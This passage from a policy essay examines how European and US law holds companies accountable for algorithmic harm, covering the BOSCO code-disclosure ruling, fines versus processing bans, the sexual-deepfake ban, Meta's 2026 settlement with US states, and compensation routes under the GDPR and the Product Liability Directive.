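Civio's *Towards transparency of automated decisions* calls the ruling a landmark victory and a key precedent. The ruling does set a precedent, but a limited one. The judges said transparency may sometimes require access to source code, and that courts must weigh the interests in each case. They also suggested the state could protect itself by making recipients promise confidentiality, which would let Civio examine the code but not publish it.

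The Spanish judges required disclosure of the code, seven months after the CJEU had found that an algorithm is a poor explanation. The two positions are compatible because the cases had different aims. CK wanted to understand one result, and a page of mathematics would not have helped her. Civio wanted to check whether a program followed the law for everybody, which requires people who can read code.

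BOSCO supports Llaneza's argument against opacity most strongly where the state makes the decision. Much of the reasoning does not apply to a bank, which builds its scorecard to compete with other banks. No decree sets how many points an applicant should lose for a postcode, so an outsider could not compare the bank's code with the law line by line, as Civio can with BOSCO's. An auditor could still check the bank's code for data that the law forbids and for unequal effects on different groups.

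## 2023 to 2026: who answers when an algorithm causes harm

An auditor who finds an unlawful rule in a bank's code can report it, but someone else has to make the bank change it or compensate the people it harmed. In her December 2023 comments to Science Media Centre Spain, Llaneza doubted that the EU was good at this kind of enforcement. She said Europe wanted to be a moral reference for technology but forgot how hard it is to regulate and punish companies that operate from outside the EU. She added that people with a specific complaint were "quite lost". People with complaints against European companies can struggle too. CK waited more than five years after her first court victory to learn what an Austrian credit agency had to tell her.

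### Fines as an operating cost

Llaneza's main objection to fines is that companies include them in their risk analysis and decide which ones are worth paying. As an invented example, suppose a company with annual revenue of 5 billion euros runs a service that will earn 400 million euros over its lifetime if the company obeys the law, and 500 million if it profiles users unlawfully. The company estimates a 20% chance of getting caught. The maximum fine for serious GDPR breaches is 4% of worldwide annual revenue, here 200 million euros, so the expected fine is 40 million. Unlawful profiling earns an extra 100 million, so the company gains 60 million on average. To deter it, the fine would have to exceed 500 million, or the chance of getting caught would have to exceed 50%.

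The result changes if the authority can also order the company to withdraw the service. If the order comes before the service has earned anything, the company loses the 500 million as well as the fine. Its expected loss is then 20% of 700 million, or 140 million, which is more than it gains by breaking the law. If the order comes in the service's last month, the company loses almost none of the 500 million.

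The GDPR lets European authorities ban a company from processing data, and the AI Act lets them have dangerous systems taken off the market. Italy used a processing ban against Amazon, according to Digital Watch's *Italy orders Amazon to stop processing sensitive employee data after privacy ruling*. Llaneza's argument is therefore stronger against fines than against EU enforcement as a whole.

Orders work less well against a company with no staff or assets in Europe. Several European authorities have fined Clearview AI, an American company that built a face recognition database from photos on the internet, but Clearview disputes their jurisdiction. Meta can less easily ignore an order because it has offices and customers in the EU that it would not want to lose.

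Claudio Novelli, a researcher at the University of Bologna who commented alongside Llaneza, was more hopeful. He called the move from self-regulation of AI models to direct oversight a necessary step. Direct oversight could raise the chance of catching the company in the example, which would make even a fine more effective. But he said that much remained open, including how the EU's new AI Office would work with national authorities, and that the next 24 months would be critical. Within that period, the Commission proposed postponing the duties for high-risk systems.

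### Technical standards and European tools

Llaneza also said that regulation no longer works without technical standards, and that standards were where "the battle must be fought". For example, the AI Act requires a credit scoring system to be appropriately accurate but sets no percentage. A standard can specify how to measure accuracy and for which groups of people. Authorities presume that a developer who follows an official European standard meets the matching duty in the Act, so the people who write the standard settle much of what the duty means. The Commission proposed delaying the high-risk duties largely because the standards were late, which supports her point.

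Relying on standards has a drawback she did not mention. Technical committees write them, and large companies can afford to send experts to every meeting, while people refused a loan rarely know the committees exist.

She would rather Europe developed competitive tools that meet its own rules. Until then, she said, it would remain "a colony of the US", and the US would sweep European regulation away or absorb it as another cost. Alfonso Valencia thought the rules would keep Europe from developing major AI models, because its companies and research groups are much smaller than their American rivals.

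European ownership would make the law easier to enforce, but it would not make systems less opaque. SCHUFA, a German company, and the Spanish state, which owns BOSCO, both fought to keep their methods secret. A European company can also calculate whether a fine is worth paying.

### Synthetic pornography

Llaneza complained in 2023 that the AI Act missed generative AI for consumers, which she called the great challenge ahead. The final act puts duties on the developers of large general-purpose models, but it did not ban tools that undress people in photographs until the EU amended it in 2026.

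She had proposed her own limits in "Victims of artificial intelligence", an opinion piece that probably dates from 2023. In the summary published by the Science Media Centre, she says that no criminal offence covers synthetic pornography and that Spain lacks the means to examine phones and the staff to handle cases quickly. She suggests that the law could allow only known developers to offer the tools, only in "professional and virtuous environments", and only for lawful purposes that respect privacy.

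Her claim about criminal law was too strong. In June 2024, a juvenile court in Badajoz held fifteen minors from Almendralejo responsible for twenty offences of degrading treatment and twenty of distributing child pornography, over fake nude images of girls. The child pornography offence does not protect adults, however. According to headlines collected by the AEPD, Spain's data protection authority, the parents of a child who made such an image of a classmate were also fined 2,000 euros.

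EU negotiators agreed on 7 May 2026 to ban AI systems that generate realistic sexual or intimate images, video or audio of people without their explicit consent, according to *The European Union agrees to Spain's proposal to ban sexual deepfakes* (2026), from La Moncloa, the Spanish prime minister's office. They also agreed to ban those that generate child pornography. The ban was part of the package of AI Act amendments in force since July, though companies may have longer to comply.

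Llaneza's proposal would restrict more tools than the ban does. Her rule would outlaw an anonymous programmer's image generator even if nobody could use it to undress people. But a tool can still cause harm when its developer is known. Everyone knew who developed Grok, the chatbot of the social network X, and Spain proposed the ban after a scandal over it. La Moncloa (2026) cites an estimate that Grok generated more than 3 million sexualised deepfakes in 11 days, including 23,000 of children.

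Neither approach deals easily with software already in circulation. *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (2025) describes open-source face-swapping models and nearly 200 "nudifying" programs that let people without technical skills make such images within minutes. Authorities can pursue a company that sells one of these programs, but they cannot recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, so punishing those who make or share the images still matters. In May 2026, the Spanish government sent Congress a bill against fake sexual images (Grace, 2026, *New law in Spain targets AI fake sexual images*).

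### Meta's settlement with the American states

In August 2026 Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, settled with 47 US states, the District of Columbia and three territories. The states had accused the company of designing features that encourage compulsive use by children and teenagers, misleading the public about the risks and unlawfully collecting data from children under 13. Llaneza responded in an opinion piece for Science Media Centre Spain titled *With Meta's deal, the ones who stand to gain are the lawyers*.

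Llaneza puts Meta's guaranteed payment at between 12.1 and 12.7 billion dollars over ten years, rising to about 17.1 billion if TikTok and YouTube adopt equivalent measures and pay as much. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) calculates totals of 12.19 and 17.21 billion from the payments in the court documents. According to Ortutay and Chan's *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026), the 18 billion that Meta announced apparently includes a separate deal with Texas.

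Llaneza miscalculates 12.1 billion as 18% of Meta's net profit for 2025. It is 20% of the profit she gives, 60.5 billion. Her yearly comparison is correct and matters more. Meta will pay about 1.27 billion a year, which is 2.1% of its annual profit, or seven and a half days' worth, and inflation will reduce the real cost. The states had valued the case at 193 billion dollars, according to *Meta's $18 billion settlement* (2026), an article by the London law firm Mishcon de Reya. Meta's share price rose by about 1% on the day of the announcement.

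The measures she lists match those in *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), the official summary from the California Attorney General's Office. Users under 18 are limited to two hours a day across both apps and have no access between midnight and 6 am. Meta must silence notifications at night and during school hours, hide the number of likes, ban filters that imitate cosmetic surgery and respond to 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours. It must also offer a feed without personalised recommendations, check users' ages and accept an independent auditor.

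Most of these duties last ten years, but Llaneza finds it striking that the daily limit, the night block and the annual audit are guaranteed for only five years. She infers that these restrictions hurt Meta most. Under the agreement, the time limits become stricter and can continue for the full ten years if Snap, TikTok and YouTube all accept equivalent limits.

Llaneza's main criticism is that Meta shifts responsibility onto families. Since parents can lift the limits, she argues, people will blame them if their children remain hooked. This is only partly convincing, because the limits are on by default and teenagers cannot remove them, so they stay in place unless parents act. That is a real improvement on the earlier safety tools. The former Meta engineer Arturo Béjar testified that those tools were designed not to work, because they were off by default and most users never activated them.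 According to Llaneza, a tool that reminded people to take a break reached only 1.8% of teenagers.

Her criticism applies much better to the feed, because the personalised feed remains the default and a teenager or parent has to choose the alternative. They also have to turn off autoplay. Messaging and videos of at least 22 minutes do not count towards the two-hour limit, so teenagers can continue with both after reaching it. Llaneza says Meta made no commitment against circumventing the restrictions, but the agreement bars it from steering teenagers who reach the limit towards messages, long videos or its other platforms.

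The best argument for the settlement is that the states got enforceable limits within months. They could have lost at trial, and Meta could have spent years appealing if they had won. Meta cannot drop the new measures as it could a voluntary feature. The auditor can examine Meta's data, systems and records and question its staff, as JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) reports, and the public will see summaries of the findings. Berta has no comparable protection against her lender. But the full audit reports on Meta are confidential, and the company can reject the auditor's recommendations.

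Florida rejected Meta's settlement as insufficient, and New Mexico's attorney general complained that it omitted protections his state had already won at trial, according to Fortune's *Meta's $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections* (2026). Meta admitted no wrongdoing, and the settlement ended the trial before its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had to testify.

### What would cost a platform more than a fine

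Llaneza distrusts the settlement partly because of what followed an earlier one. In 2019 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) fined Facebook 5 billion dollars for breaching a 2012 privacy order and imposed an independent assessor and a privacy committee. In 2023 the FTC alleged further breaches and tried to stop Meta from making money from children's data, but the case has stalled. Meta's advertising revenue rose from 69.7 billion dollars in 2019 to 196.2 billion in 2025. This growth shows that the fine did little damage to the business, though it doesn't show that the privacy measures failed.

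She thinks two other measures would have changed the outcome. One was to hold Zuckerberg personally liable, since he controls about 61% of the votes. The other was to split off Instagram and WhatsApp, but in November 2025 a court found that Meta did not hold monopoly power.

A third would be to repeal or reform Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act of 1996, which generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. Llaneza argues that the protection dates from a time when websites could not review everything they hosted, whereas platforms now use AI to read, rank and select posts. She notes that in a 2024 case against TikTok, a court treated the recommendation algorithm as the company's own expression, which Section 230 does not protect. On that view, Meta could be liable for recommending a cruel post to a thirteen-year-old, though still not for the post itself.

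Spain's prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, announced in February 2026 that he would hold platform executives accountable. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Pedro Sánchez announces that Spain will ban children under 16* (2026), Llaneza said she expected such a law to have little effect until the executive concerned set foot in Spain, but thought people would be more careful if their own assets were at stake. Personal liability would change the earlier calculation, because shareholders bear most of a company's fine.

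All these measures assume that the platforms' design harms children, but researchers disagree about how much. José César Perales, a psychologist at the University of Granada, said in the same article that most studies find only correlations, and modest ones. Llaneza (2026) later criticized a review that questioned bans for teenagers, objecting that its authors had ties to companies in the industry and used the same weak trials both to dismiss the evidence for bans and to conclude that restrictions do little. She found a Los Angeles jury's March 2026 verdict against Meta and YouTube more convincing, because the jury had heard evidence that the companies designed their platforms to be addictive.

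A jury can establish what a company knew and intended, but one verdict cannot show how much social media harms teenagers in general. Llaneza's argument from precaution is better. She says public health measures require only reasonable signs of harm, proportionality and no proven alternative, not certainty. Perales opposed the ban and thought regulating platform design and making algorithms more transparent would probably work much better, so the two hold similar views on design.

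The EU may get further on this than the American states did. In preliminary findings in July 2026, the Commission objected to infinite scrolling, autoplay and push notifications under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. It wants Meta to disable these features by default and can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue. The maximum fine would be about $12 billion based on Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion. That is close to the entire guaranteed American payment, but Meta would not have ten years to pay it.

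### What a harmed person can claim in the EU

The American settlement money goes to the states, though individuals can still bring their own claims. In the EU, someone harmed by a score or a platform's algorithm can seek compensation under two main laws.

Article 82 of the GDPR covers compensation for financial loss and non-material harm such as distress. The person claiming it must prove that the organisation broke the GDPR, that she suffered damage and that the breach caused it. The Court of Justice confirmed this in May 2023 in a case against Austria's postal service, which had used an algorithm to infer people's political leanings. A man offended by the result had asked for 1,000 euros. The Court held that a breach alone does not entitle anyone to compensation, but that national courts cannot require the harm to reach a minimum level of seriousness.

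A wrongful credit refusal can qualify for compensation under Article 82 if the lender or credit agency broke the GDPR. Suppose Berta's lender refused her automatically without a legal ground, and she borrowed 10,000 euros elsewhere for a year at 12% instead of 8%, losing about 400 euros. The lender will argue that a human reviewer would have refused her too, and if the court agrees, the breach did not cause her loss. She would have a stronger case if the lender had confused her with a debtor of the same name. She cannot claim compensation under Article 82 if the lender followed the GDPR but wrongly predicted that she would default.

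Few people would sue over 400 euros. Companies with larger losses may get further with competition law. According to the Associated Press's *Spanish court orders Meta to pay nearly half a billion euros*, a Madrid court found that Meta had gained an unfair market advantage by using personal data in breach of European law. The court awarded the damages to Spanish media companies, not to the people whose data Meta had used.

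The new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and it counts software, including AI, as a product. The manufacturer is liable for damage from a defect even if it was not at fault. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of data not used for work. It does not cover purely financial loss, discrimination or invasion of privacy on their own, so a wrongful credit refusal falls outside it.

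A teenager with diagnosed depression might have a claim if she can show that a defect in a platform's software caused it. Under the directive, a court can order the company to disclose evidence. It can also presume that the software was defective, or that the defect caused her depression, if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and her claim is likely to be right. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, she may also be able to sue its EU importer or authorised representative. Apps already on the market stay under the old rules unless the company substantially modifies them, for instance through an update.

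The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022, might have helped Berta more. It would have made evidence about high-risk AI systems easier to obtain and causation easier to prove in claims under national law, some of which cover purely financial loss. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and withdrew it later that year. Berta can still use her right of access to learn how the lender scored her, but she has to prove under the ordinary rules that she lost the loan because of a breach.
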